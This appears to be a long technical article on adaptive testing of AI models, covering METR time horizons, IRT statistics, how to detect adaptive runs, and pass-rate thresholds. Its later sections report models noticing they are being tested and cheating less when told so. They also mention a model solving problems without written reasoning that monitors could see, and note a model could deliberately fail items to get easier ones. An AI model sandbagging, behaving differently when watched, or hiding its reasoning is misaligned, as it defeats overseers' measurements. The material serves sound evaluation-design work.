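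A METR research note from March 2026 gives the formula. If h is the model's horizon and t is the task's length, then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

This is the 2PL with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, except that the item's discrimination is replaced by a slope β that belongs to the AI model.

The formula assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tested this by estimating difficulty from AI models' results alone and comparing it with human time. The logarithm of human time rose roughly linearly with difficulty, and difficulty accounted for 81 percent of the variation in that logarithm. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to a task that took people about 2.26 times as long.

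METR avoids a much higher success rate for practical reasons. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it hard to time people reliably. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR, estimated that this would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. The result would also be more sensitive to broken tasks. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, no model could pass more than 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would be zero. At a success rate of one half, a few broken tasks matter much less and each attempt gives the most information.

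#### Running out of long tasks

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated, even though METR had just expanded it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the curve past the data.

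This is the same problem as an item bank that is too easy. A model that passes most of the longest tasks must have a long horizon, but the tasks can't measure how long. The only real remedy is harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

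#### From 50 to 80 percent

METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, which follows from the same curve:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon when the slope is 1, but only a tenth when the slope is 0.6. At the lower slope, a model that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks would succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about an hour. People therefore can't use the 50 percent horizon to decide which tasks they can safely hand over.

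The 80 percent figure is not an independent measurement either, because a single slope has to fit both the easy and the hard tasks. In METR's March note, changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes almost doubled the 80 percent horizon, to over two hours. But the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The curve had become steeper, which lowered the predicted pass rates for long tasks.

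One critic argued in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long because they describe tasks of typical difficulty for their length, not tasks chosen at random from those of that length. Where a model has an 80 percent chance of completing a typical task, its average success rate on random tasks of the same length is lower, because unusually hard tasks reduce the average more than unusually easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes, while the critic's figure for random tasks was 0.8 minutes.

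METR's researchers replied that their curve already reflects random tasks, because they fit it to every attempt at tasks of each length. The critic agreed that METR's method didn't measure typical tasks but disputed that it measured random ones. A statistician who works with METR used the random-task definition in another analysis and got 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the critic had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. The "ten times too long" claim therefore looks doubtful, but the wide disagreement is a good reason to treat any 80 percent horizon as rough.

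Equal multiples of time may not mean equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each equal multiple of task time adds the same difficulty. They found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

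The growth trend has been more robust than the horizons of individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by at most 10 percent, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR (2026) got the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, from its old and expanded suites. Horizons are good evidence that models have improved quickly on this kind of task, but they don't reliably show that one model is 20 percent ahead of another.

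### Half of the items, or each item half the time

A model with a 50 percent success rate might pass half of the tasks every time and fail the other half every time, or it might have an even chance on every task. METR's data lie between these extremes. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks in the range of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

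The difference is clearest at temperature zero, where a language model always picks its most likely next word. In principle, it then gives the same answer every time, so each item is either a pass or a fail, and a "50 percent chance" means the model passes half of the items at that difficulty. In practice, results can still vary a little between runs, as Wu and colleagues point out.

Even a perfectly repeatable answer may depend on the question's wording. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, compared original questions with reworded versions in 56 combinations of task and open-source language model. In 38 of them, results on the original wording differed systematically from results on the reworded versions, by up to 15 percentage points. A model that always fails an item as written might pass half of its rewordings.

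None of this changes the expected pass rate for one attempt per item, but it greatly affects the results of repeated attempts. The table compares three models that each pass half of their items on the first try. The middle column follows GPT-5's pattern and assumes an even chance of passing each mixed item.

| Result | Always the same answer | One third pass, one third fail, one third mixed | Even chance on every item |
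|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on one attempt | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Passes at least once in four attempts | 50% | 65% | 94% |
| Passes all four attempts | 50% | 35% | 6% |

Real agents differ in this way too. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks that involved finding and repairing software security flaws. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had similar success rates on a single attempt, 64 and 67 percent. GPT-6 Astra passed 138 tasks on all four attempts and had mixed results on 44, while Opus 5.5 passed 132 every time and had mixed results on 66. Retries helped Opus 5.5 more, and it passed 79 percent of the tasks at least once, against 73 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A user who can check results and retry would prefer Opus 5.5, but one who needs the same tasks to work every time might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

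Repeated attempts also give less information about ability than the same number of new items. With GPT-5's pattern, four attempts at one item give only about as much information as 1.3 separate items, so ten items attempted four times each are equivalent to about 13 items attempted once. Treating the 40 answers as independent would make the standard error much too small.

Liu and colleagues avoid this by counting a task as passed if at least half of the attempts succeed, but that rule treats a task passed half the time the same as one passed every time. Nguyen and Fithian instead keep all the attempts and estimate how strongly results on the same task are correlated.

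To rank models by ability, evaluators should usually spend their budget on new items. If users will retry failures or need consistent results, evaluators should repeat some items and report how often the model passes at least once and how often it passes every time.

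## Whether a short run reveals that the test was adaptive

Whether a short run reveals that the test was adaptive depends on what information the observer has. A reader of a published result may have only the list of passes and fails. An auditor with the full log also has the difficulty of each item. The model being tested receives the questions, but usually neither their difficulties nor its own marks.

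### What passes and fails give away

If an adaptive test works exactly as intended, its passes and fails look like tosses of a fair coin. To prove this, write the answers as x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. The chance of a particular sequence is the chance of its first answer, times the chance of its second answer given the first, and so on:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

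Suppose the software chooses each item so that, given all the earlier answers, the model is predicted to be equally likely to pass or fail. The probability of a sequence of answers is the product of the probabilities of each answer given the earlier ones. Each of these is one half, so every sequence of n answers has probability 1/2ⁿ. Ten straight passes are as likely as any other sequence of ten answers, at 1 in 1,024.

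The predicted probability is an average over the abilities the model might have, weighted by how plausible each one is given the earlier answers. Suppose a model's ability is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The stronger model would pass a first item of difficulty 0 73 percent of the time and the weaker one 27 percent, so the prediction is one half. After a pass, the odds are 73 to 27 that the model is the stronger one. To keep the prediction at one half, the software now needs an item of difficulty 0.52, which the stronger model would pass 62 percent of the time and the weaker one 18 percent. Weighted 73 to 27, those chances average one half. After a fail, the next item would need a difficulty of −0.52.

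| First two answers | If ability is 1 | If ability is −1 | If the reader doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, pass | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| Pass, fail | 28% | 22% | 25% |
| Fail, pass | 22% | 28% | 25% |
| Fail, fail | 5% | 45% | 25% |

A pass makes it more likely that the model being tested is the stronger one, which on its own would raise the chance of another pass. The software makes the next item just hard enough to cancel that increase.

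For a reader who knows the ability in advance, one of the middle columns applies, and the answers there are far from fair coin flips. The stronger model is about nine times as likely to start with two passes as with two fails. As the software's estimate approaches the true ability later in the run, this reader will also see roughly even odds, so any evidence is in the early answers. If the software also started with the true ability, it would give items matched to that ability throughout, and the answers would look like fair coin flips to every reader.

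The fair-coin result also requires the reader to share the software's prior. If the software expects an ability near 0 but the reader knows that this developer's models usually score near 2, the reader will expect a string of early passes. The software must also be able to select a suitable item at every step, which it can't do when the bank runs out of hard items or when topic quotas force a poor match.

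A crude selection rule can also make the answers look less like coin tosses. The hand-worked rule described earlier starts with a move of 2 logits. If abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 logit, a model that passes the first item will pass the second only about 20 percent of the time. Its early answers therefore switch between pass and fail more often than tosses of a fair coin would. The same argument applies to a test that aims for a different pass rate. If the software keeps the predicted chance of a pass at 68 percent throughout, for example, the answers look like tosses of a coin weighted to land heads 68 percent of the time.

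### How many answers a reader would need

If a model has an independent 50 percent chance of passing each item, its pass rate can vary widely in a short run. With 20 items, about 96 percent of runs have between 6 and 14 passes, a pass rate of 30 to 70 percent. Streaks don't mean much either, since 46 percent of such runs contain at least five passes or five failures in a row.

A low pass rate is therefore telling only to someone who knows what a fixed test would have given. Suppose a reader knows that a model passes a share p of a benchmark, and wants to tell whether a new run drew items at random from it or matched them to the model. If the reader accepts a 5 percent risk of error in each direction, the number of items needed is about

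n = 2.71 × (1/2 + √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 1/2)²

where 2.71 is the square of 1.645, the point that cuts off the top 5 percent of a bell curve. This takes about 25 items if the model passes 80 percent of the benchmark, 62 if it passes 70 percent, and 265 if it passes 60 percent. The ATLAS runs described earlier, which averaged 41 to 89 items at the strictest setting, are long enough for the first comparison but far too short for the last.

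Even a long run with a low pass rate shows only that the items were harder than the benchmark's average. The tester might have picked them in advance. Ndzomga's filter, which drops the easiest and hardest tasks, would lower a strong agent's pass rate without any adaptation.

A reader who has no idea how hard the fixed test would have been learns even less from the score. If every fixed-test score from 0 to 20 seems equally likely, each has a probability of 1 in 21, or 4.8 percent. If the adaptive test behaves like a series of fair coin flips, it gives exactly 10 passes 17.6 percent of the time. Ten passes out of 20 shift the odds towards an adaptive test by a factor of only 3.7, and no other score shifts them further. For 50 passes out of 100, the factor is 8. Evidence for a fixed test can be much stronger. Eighteen passes out of 20 shift the odds towards one by a factor of more than 260,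 though an adaptive test whose item bank is too easy could produce the same score.

Results from several models give stronger evidence. If five models each passed 10 of 20 items, and the reader had expected their scores on a fixed test to be unrelated, the combined factor would be nearly 700. But this isn't proof, because a fixed test with equal numbers of trivial and impossible items would also give every model 50 percent.

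### What the difficulties add

An auditor would recognise that odd test at once, because its items are far from any model's level. In an adaptive run, item difficulty approaches one level in steps that shrink as the ability estimate becomes more certain. Wise and Kingsbury (2000), in *Practical Issues in Developing and Maintaining a Computerized Adaptive Testing Program*, describe this pattern for Bayesian selection, where difficulty varies quite a bit at first and then the changes become "smaller and smaller". They add that maximum likelihood estimates produce more abrupt changes.

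The pattern can be faint. Wise and Kingsbury describe school tests that start from the pupil's previous result or, if there is none, from the average for the pupil's grade. A run that starts at the right level needs no large early changes in difficulty, so its difficulties may look like those of a peaked fixed test. They also say virtually every adaptive test in use restricts its choice of items, for example by topic or by how often an item may appear. These restrictions add jumps in difficulty unrelated to the last answer.

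Even in a fixed test with its items in random order, harder items tend to follow passes and easier ones tend to follow fails, so this more obvious sign of an adaptive test is misleading. An item that the model has just passed was probably one of the easier ones, so the next item will probably be harder. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The effect can be large. In a shuffled test where half the items are 2 logits below the model's ability and half are 2 logits above it, the model passes 88 percent of the easy items and 12 percent of the hard ones. When the difficulty changes after a pass, it therefore goes up 88 percent of the time, even though the order is random. If the difficulties are normally distributed around the model's ability, with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the next item is harder than the one just passed about 62 percent of the time.

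The auditor can avoid this mistake by comparing how hard the next items are, instead of how much the difficulty changed. In a shuffled test, items that follow passes are on average almost exactly as hard as items that follow fails, while in an adaptive test they are harder. In the worked run of model A, for instance, the average difficulty was 2.0 after passes and 1.6 after fails.

That difference alone could be luck in a run of ten, so a stricter check uses the whole record. The auditor calculates how far each item's difficulty was from the ability estimate based on the earlier answers, then shuffles the items with their answers thousands of times and repeats the calculation for each order. If the test was a fixed set of items in shuffled order, the real order should give a typical result, because it was also random. If the items were closer to the estimate in the real order than in nearly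 all the random ones, the test was probably adaptive. This check doesn't cover fixed tests that run from easy to hard, because their order was never random.

An auditor who has the software and the item bank can determine whether the test was adaptive by replaying the run. Given the recorded answers and the random seed, if there was one, the selection rule should pick the same items in the same order. If the software isn't available, comparing the log with a second model's is a good substitute. A fixed test gives both models the same items. Random draws give them different items of about the same average difficulty, and an adaptive test gives the stronger model harder items.

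### What the model can notice

If the testers send each item in a new conversation and the model keeps no memory between conversations, the model can't detect that the test is adaptive. A question may be hard for the model, but it has no earlier questions to compare it with. In the trials on recorded answers, the models had no adaptation to detect because they had answered every item before the software chose any.

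If all the items are in one conversation, the model can compare them and could notice that the test was adaptive. If the testers also tell it which answers were right, it is in nearly the same position as an auditor who has to estimate the difficulties by eye. Without that feedback, it also has to judge whether its own answers were right.

#### Evidence from people

People who take adaptive tests are in much the same position as a model without feedback. They remember earlier questions but don't learn whether they got them right. Researchers have studied whether people notice the changes in difficulty, because noticing them could help people cheat. If a test-taker guesses an answer and the next question seems easier, the guess was probably wrong, and a test-taker who could return to that question would know to change the answer. Kingsbury described this strategy in 1996. Wise and Kingsbury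 reported in 2000 that almost no adaptive tests in use let people review their answers.

The strategy requires a good sense of item difficulty, which most people seem to lack. Wise and colleagues (1999), in *Examinee judgments of changes in item difficulty*, concluded from two studies that test-takers were "not highly proficient" at telling items apart by difficulty. In a third study, using the strategy only for guessed answers raised scores slightly on average, but using it for every pair of consecutive items lowered them. A likely reason is that people who misjudge difficulty will change some right answers to wrong ones, which does more harm when they had good grounds for the original answer.

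Teaching people to use judgments of item difficulty when reviewing their answers didn't help. In *Can Examinees Use Judgments of Item Difficulty to Improve Proficiency Estimates*, Vispoel, Clough and colleagues gave adaptive vocabulary tests to people who had learned one of two strategies for doing this and to people who had learned neither. They randomly assigned people to review their answers either after the whole test or only within successive blocks of items. Ability estimates rose more after ordinary review than after review with a strategy, in large part because people misjudged which items were harder.

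Difficulty is easier to judge outside a test. In *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments*, judges from different backgrounds ranked SAT mathematics questions by difficulty in sets of seven, and did reasonably well, with little variation between judges. They could look at the questions side by side, whereas a test-taker has to compare the current question with a remembered one while trying to answer it. Adaptive testing also makes the comparison harder as successive items get closer in difficulty. A person with a 50 percent chance on one item still has a 45 percent chance on an item 0.2 logits harder.

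People do notice that the test is hard. *Computer Adaptive vs. Non-adaptive Medical Progress Testing* surveyed 526 medical students after an adaptive version of their regular knowledge test. About 90 percent said the information about adaptive testing had been clear and they knew what to expect. More than 99 percent of the questions were within 0.1 of the student's estimated ability. Yet only 24 percent of the students thought the adaptive version suited their level better, while almost 80 percent found it more difficult than the usual one. Kimura (2017), in *The impacts of computer adaptive testing from a variety of perspectives*, likewise says that many people feel discouraged after an adaptive test. Both findings fit what a reader can learn from passes and fails. People used to getting most answers right notice a lower success rate, but they can't tell from it why it is lower.

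#### Why language models might do better or worse

A language model has some advantages over these students. It can reread every earlier question in the conversation, and the Stanford work on predicting difficulty from text suggests that a question's wording carries information about its difficulty. In software tasks, the time people need also closely tracks difficulty for AI, so a model that can estimate that time can use it as a fair guide to difficulty.

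But the model's impressions of difficulty can be wrong, since some questions that look trivial are hard for language models. A model that misjudges such a question will probably also be confident in its wrong answer, so the next item would be easier for no apparent reason. On programming tasks, a model can often run its code to check whether it works, even if the testers give no feedback. Adaptation should therefore be easiest to notice in a long series of programming tasks within one conversation, and hardest in a short series of knowledge questions.

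Evaluators can test whether a short run reveals adaptation by showing a model the items and answers from an adaptive run, either in the original order or shuffled, and asking which order it was given. A model that does no better than chance with the complete record is unlikely to detect adaptation during a run.

Evaluators shouldn't rely on a model's written reasoning to show whether it has noticed that a test is adaptive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing down their working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model AISI had tested. Noticing that questions get harder after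 right answers is surely a simpler inference, so a model could make it without leaving any trace in its written reasoning.

### Suspecting a test is a different matter

A model can suspect that it is in a test without noticing any adaptation. One exam-style question may be enough, even in a new conversation. This kind of suspicion is now common. In one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let overseers track what a model is doing are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

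A model may suspect that it is being tested and then carry on as before. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where the suspicion affected behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the results. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, the readings linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of in what direction or by how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

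In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI gave agents long tasks with warnings, restrictions or obstacles along the way, and measured how often they responded well. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Agents responded well much more often when they were told what the evaluation was actually measuring, and much less often when they were told the wrong aim.

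A smaller experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) seems to conflict with this result. It used a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour" lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the results, which came from a couple of days' work, very tentative. The two experiments may also be compatible, because the added line hints at what the benchmark measures, and Hsu and Arnesen found that this kind of information matters.

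These studies concern how a model behaves, so they apply most directly to adaptive tests of safety. In a test of mathematics or programming, a model that suspects it is being tested should do little harm to the results if it tries its best. None of the figures shows whether models notice adaptation, because a model might be certain that it is being tested without knowing that its last answer determined the next question.

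A model that notices the test is adaptive and knows how it works could fail on purpose to get easier items. People who are allowed to review their answers can try something similar by giving wrong answers first and correcting them later. *A Closer Look at Using Judgments of Item Difficulty to Change Answers* (2005) notes that limiting review to small blocks of items protects against this. Language-model tests rarely need such a rule, because the evaluator can record the first answer as final.

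### What an evaluator should disclose

Readers can't tell from passes and fails that a test was adaptive, so the evaluator has to tell them, preferably right beside the pass rate. Otherwise, someone who knows that a model usually scores 80 percent may mistake 50 percent for a sudden decline. The evaluator should also give the pass rate that the selection rule is designed to produce, because it isn't always one half.

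An auditor needs the complete log that *Are We Testing Too Much?* recommends, with the order of the items, their difficulties, discriminations and guessing floors, and each answer. The auditor also needs the item bank version, the starting estimate, the selection and stopping rules, and the random seed. Without the starting estimate, for example, an auditor can't tell whether a flat series of difficulties came from an accurate starting estimate or from a fixed test.

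Publishing the full text of the items would make the item bank unreliable. Wise and Kingsbury explain that as more test-takers know an item in advance, it becomes easier and distinguishes less well between strong and weak test-takers, so its calibrated values no longer apply. Models could learn published items in training, which would have the same effect. A public log can instead identify each item by a code and give its calibrated values, while auditors see the text in private.

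The evaluator should also report what information the model was given: whether the items shared a conversation, whether the model was told which answers were right, and whether its instructions mentioned a test or explained how it worked. In a shared conversation, earlier questions might also have made later ones easier or harder. The difficulties would then depend on the order of the items, and a calibration based on separate conversations might not apply.

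## What happens to pass-rate thresholds under adaptive testing

Many rules set a minimum or maximum pass rate on a test. A buyer may require a model to pass 80 percent of a benchmark, or a developer may promise extra safeguards for any model that passes half of a set of dangerous tasks. Such a rate makes sense only if everyone knows which items it refers to. An adaptive run matches the difficulty of the items to the model, so almost no model will reach 80 percent, and about half of all runs will reach 50 percent, however capable the models are.

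An evaluator can still apply the rule by converting the pass rate into an ability and comparing the model's estimated ability with that.

### An 80 percent threshold on two tests

Suppose the 80 percent rule refers to a large reference set of Rasch items, with difficulties spread evenly from −3 to +3. The expected-score curve is the average of a model's chances of passing the individual items, and for evenly spread items that average is an integral:

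expected score = (1/6) × ∫ 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))) db, with b running from −3 to 3

The factor of one sixth is there because the difficulties cover six logits. Working out the integral gives

expected score = (1/6) × ln[(1 + exp(θ + 3)) / (1 + exp(θ − 3))]

For an ability of 1, the fraction inside the logarithm is about 49. Its natural logarithm is 3.89, and a sixth of that is 0.65, or 65 percent.

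| Ability | Expected pass rate on the reference set | Expected pass rate in a matched adaptive run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | about 50% |
| 2.15 | 80% | about 50% |
| 3 | 88% | about 50% |

On the reference set, one of these models scores below the threshold, one scores exactly at it and one scores above it, but their adaptive pass rates are too similar to distinguish them. If every item is perfectly matched to the model taking it, each of the three will pass at least 32 of 40 items, or 80 percent, in about one run in 11,000.

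The harm from applying a pass-rate threshold to adaptive runs depends on what the threshold is for. A buyer who uses it to screen models will reject nearly all of them, and someone will soon notice the mistake. If the threshold is meant to flag a dangerous capability, almost no model will reach it, and the mistake could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Finding the cut ability

The cut ability is the ability at which the expected-score curve reaches the threshold. For this reference set, solving the formula for θ gives the cut ability for any threshold s:

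cut ability = ln[(exp(6s) − 1) / (exp(3) − exp(6s − 3))]

When s is 0.8, the answer is 2.15. Real reference sets have unevenly spread difficulties, and often different discriminations and guessing floors, so they have no such simple formula. The software instead averages the items' curves and searches for the ability at which the average reaches the threshold.

As long as the curve rises with ability, comparing a model's ability with the cut ability gives the same verdict as comparing its predicted score with 80 percent. Suppose a run of 40 items puts model G at 2.6, with a standard error of 0.32. Its predicted score is 85 percent. The 95 percent range for its ability is about 1.98 to 3.22, which corresponds to scores of 78 to 90 percent. Model G probably meets the threshold, but the run hasn't settled the question. (Using p-IRT, which counts the observed answers as well, would change the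 predicted score little if the reference set is large.)

A cut ability applies only to the reference set used to calculate it. If every item in the set were one logit harder, a model would need an ability of 3.15 to pass 80 percent. Evaluators should therefore fix the reference set before testing and publish its version with the cut ability. Otherwise, someone could loosen the rule by adding easy items to the set while keeping the 80 percent threshold.

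### How much 40 items can settle

An adaptive run estimates the score on the reference set more precisely than a random sample of the same size. We can compare the two methods using a model exactly at the pass threshold.

For 40 matched Rasch items, the standard error is 2/√40, or 0.316 logits, so the 95 percent margin is 1.96 × 0.316, or 0.62 logits. Multiplying the margin by the slope of the expected-score curve converts it to percentage points. For this reference set, the slope is one sixth of the difference between the chances of passing the easiest and the hardest items. At an ability of 2.15, those chances are 99.4 and 29.9 percent, so the slope is 11.6 points per logit and the margin is about 7 points.

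For 40 items drawn at random from the reference set, the standard error of the pass rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or 6.3 points. The margin is 1.96 times that, or about 12 points. An evaluator would need about 120 random items to reduce the margin to 7 points. Scoring the 40 random items by ability instead of pass rate would reduce the margin only to 10–11 points, so in this example most of the gain comes from choosing matched items.

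The 7-point figure depends on stronger assumptions. Rasch's formula must be right, the testers must know every difficulty exactly, and all 40 items must match the model's true ability. The first few items of a real run won't match, so the true margin is slightly wider. The range is also lopsided because the curve bends, so 0.62 logits either side of the cut corresponds to scores from 72 to 86 percent. The random sample's margin doesn't depend on the curve, but it is calculated on the assumption that the reference set is much larger than the sample. If the set had only 100 items, a random 40 would cover a good part of it, and the margin would shrink to just under 10 points.

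The number of items needed for a pass-fail decision depends mostly on how close the model is to the cut. The last column below shows how many matched items give 95 percent confidence in that decision, as calculated by Linacre. The middle column converts each distance from the cut into a score on the example reference set.

| Distance of the estimate from the cut (logits) | Distance from 80% on the reference set | Matched items needed |
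|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 to 13 points | 16 |
| 0.5 | 5 to 6 points | 62 |
| 0.3 | 3 to 4 points | 171 |
| 0.2 | 2 points | 385 |
| 0.1 | 1 point | 1,537 |

A short adaptive run can separate a model that would score 65 percent from one that would score 80. It can't separate 79 from 81, and neither can most fixed benchmarks, because few have the 1,500 items needed. Anyone who sets a threshold should say what happens when a model scores too close to it for the test to show whether the model passed.

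### A threshold of one half

A 50 percent threshold is the easiest to misapply, because an adaptive pass rate near 50 percent looks like a normal, close result. Suppose an evaluator wrongly applies the rule "at least 50 percent" to the raw pass rate of a 40-item adaptive run. A model with an ability of 3, which would pass 88 percent of the reference set, and a model with an ability of −3, which would pass 12 percent, would each meet the rule in about 56 percent of runs. The figure is slightly above one half because exactly 20 passes counts as meeting the rule.

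Repeating the run doesn't help. More items bring the pass rate closer to the 50 percent threshold, so the verdict still depends on chance or on small mismatches in difficulty.

A 50 percent threshold causes no special trouble once it is translated into a cut ability. That ability is 0, in the middle of the reference set, where a bank like this has plenty of suitable items. The curve is steeper there, at 15 points per logit, so the margin for 40 matched items is about 9 points, compared with 15 or 16 for 40 random items. A handful of items would be enough to classify a model at 3 or −3, because it is so far from the cut.

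### A threshold of one in twenty

A 5 percent threshold is harder to translate. Its cut ability on this reference set is −4.05, more than a logit below the easiest item. A model at the cut has a 26 percent chance of passing that item, so the software can't give it any matched items. If the bank covers the same range as the reference set, the run will use almost only the easiest items, and the evaluator has to rely on the curve for all the others.

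The calculated precision does not reflect this weakness. Forty items at the easy end give a standard error of 0.36 logits, and the curve is nearly flat at such low abilities, so the margin is only about 3 points. That margin holds only if the curve correctly predicts results on items the model was not given. According to the curve, 60 percent of the model's passes on the reference set would come from the easiest sixth of the items, and 40 percent from the rest.

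Suppose a lenient judge wrongly passes 2 percent of the answers that should fail, on easy and hard items alike. The model would then score 6.9 percent on the reference set instead of 5, which is clearly over the limit. On 40 of the easiest items, the expected number of passes would rise only from 10.4 to 11.0, which is too small a change to notice. The adaptive run would not reveal the problem because nearly all the extra passes are on items it leaves out.

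For a limit this low, random sampling is safer and requires fairly few items. If a model's true pass rate on a large set were 5 percent, its chance of passing none of 59 random items would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. A model with no passes in 59 items is therefore below the limit with 95 percent confidence, whatever the shape of the curve. To allow for a stray pass, an evaluator can instead accept at most one pass in 93 items or at most two in 124. A model with a true rate of 1 percent would meet the two-in-124 rule about 87 percent of the time.

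High thresholds have the same problem. The cut ability is +3.19 for a 90 percent threshold and +4.05 for a 95 percent threshold, which is above the hardest item. To check such thresholds adaptively, evaluators need an item bank that extends well beyond the reference set in difficulty.

### The nursing exam's stopping rules

A test that only needs to determine whether a test-taker is above or below a certain ability level, called the cut ability, can stop as soon as the answer is clear. Test developers call this a classification test. The NCLEX, the American nursing exam, is one, and its cut ability is the passing standard. NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)* describes three ways the exam can reach a decision.

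The test usually stops once there is 95 percent confidence that the candidate's ability is above or below the passing standard. If the candidate reaches the maximum number of items first, the result depends only on the final ability estimate, and a candidate at or above the standard passes. If time runs out before either happens, a candidate who has answered fewer than the minimum number of items fails automatically, and anyone else passes or fails on the final estimate.

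With perfectly matched Rasch items, the 95 percent margin of error is 0.43 logits on the shortest exam (85 items) and 0.32 logits on the longest (150 items). A candidate whose estimate is half a logit from the passing standard can therefore stop after 85 items. If the estimate is still within about 0.3 logits of the standard after 150 items, the software makes the pass-fail decision with less than 95 percent confidence.

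Evaluators of AI models could copy the first two rules, but the third needs care. Failing a candidate who doesn't finish a nursing exam protects patients, but in a test for dangerous capabilities, a low score is the reassuring result. Treating an unfinished run as a fail would therefore clear a model without adequate testing, as might happen when an agent uses up its time or computing budget after only a few tasks. The cautious default is to treat such a model as above the cut until someone completes the test.

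The 95 percent rule also understates the error rate, because a 95 percent interval is meant for a single check and the software checks after every item. A candidate just below the standard therefore has many chances to pass during a lucky streak. A minimum test length reduces the problem, because luck affects the estimate less after 85 items than after ten.

### The sequential probability ratio test

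Another kind of stopping rule is designed for repeated checks. Abraham Wald described the sequential probability ratio test in a 1947 book, and Mark Reckase later applied it to adaptive tests. The tester picks two ability levels, one clearly below the cut and one clearly above it. The software updates the odds between them after every answer and stops the test when the odds favor one level strongly enough.

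For the 80 percent threshold, the tester might pick abilities of 1.65 and 2.65, half a logit either side of the cut at 2.15. Models with these abilities would score 74 and 85 percent on the reference set. Suppose all the items have a difficulty of 2.15. A model with the higher ability would pass each item 62 percent of the time, and one with the lower ability 38 percent. Each pass therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the higher ability by 1.65, and each fail divides them by the same factor.

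Wald showed that if the tester accepts a 5 percent chance of error in each direction, the test should end when the odds in favor of either ability reach 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. A lead of six passes or six fails multiplies the odds by 1.65 six times, which gives about 20, while a lead of five gives only about 12. The tester therefore stops when passes outnumber fails by six, or fails outnumber passes by six.

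The table shows how this rule works for models above the cut. By symmetry, the figures are the same for models equally far below it.

| Model's distance above the cut (logits) | Chance of passing each item | Chance of a correct decision | Average number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | no correct side | 36 |
| 0.25 | 56% | 82% | 31 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 95% | 22 |
| 1 | 73% | 99.8% | 13 |
| 2 | 88% | over 99.99% | 8 |

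A test with a fixed number of items at the same difficulty would need about 43 items to match the 95 percent accuracy in the third row, about twice the average of 22. The saving is larger for models farther from the cut. Models very close to the cut sometimes take far more items than average, so the tester should set a maximum length. The 5 percent error limit doesn't cover a model between the two chosen abilities, as the second row shows. Moving the two abilities closer together would cover such models but lengthen the test.

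If missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, a tester might allow a 1 percent chance of a miss and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. By the same calculation, the model then counts as above the cut once its passes lead by five, but as below it only once its fails lead by nine. On average, the test would take about 20 items to flag a model half a logit above the cut and about 32 to clear one half a logit below it.

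### Choosing items at the cut

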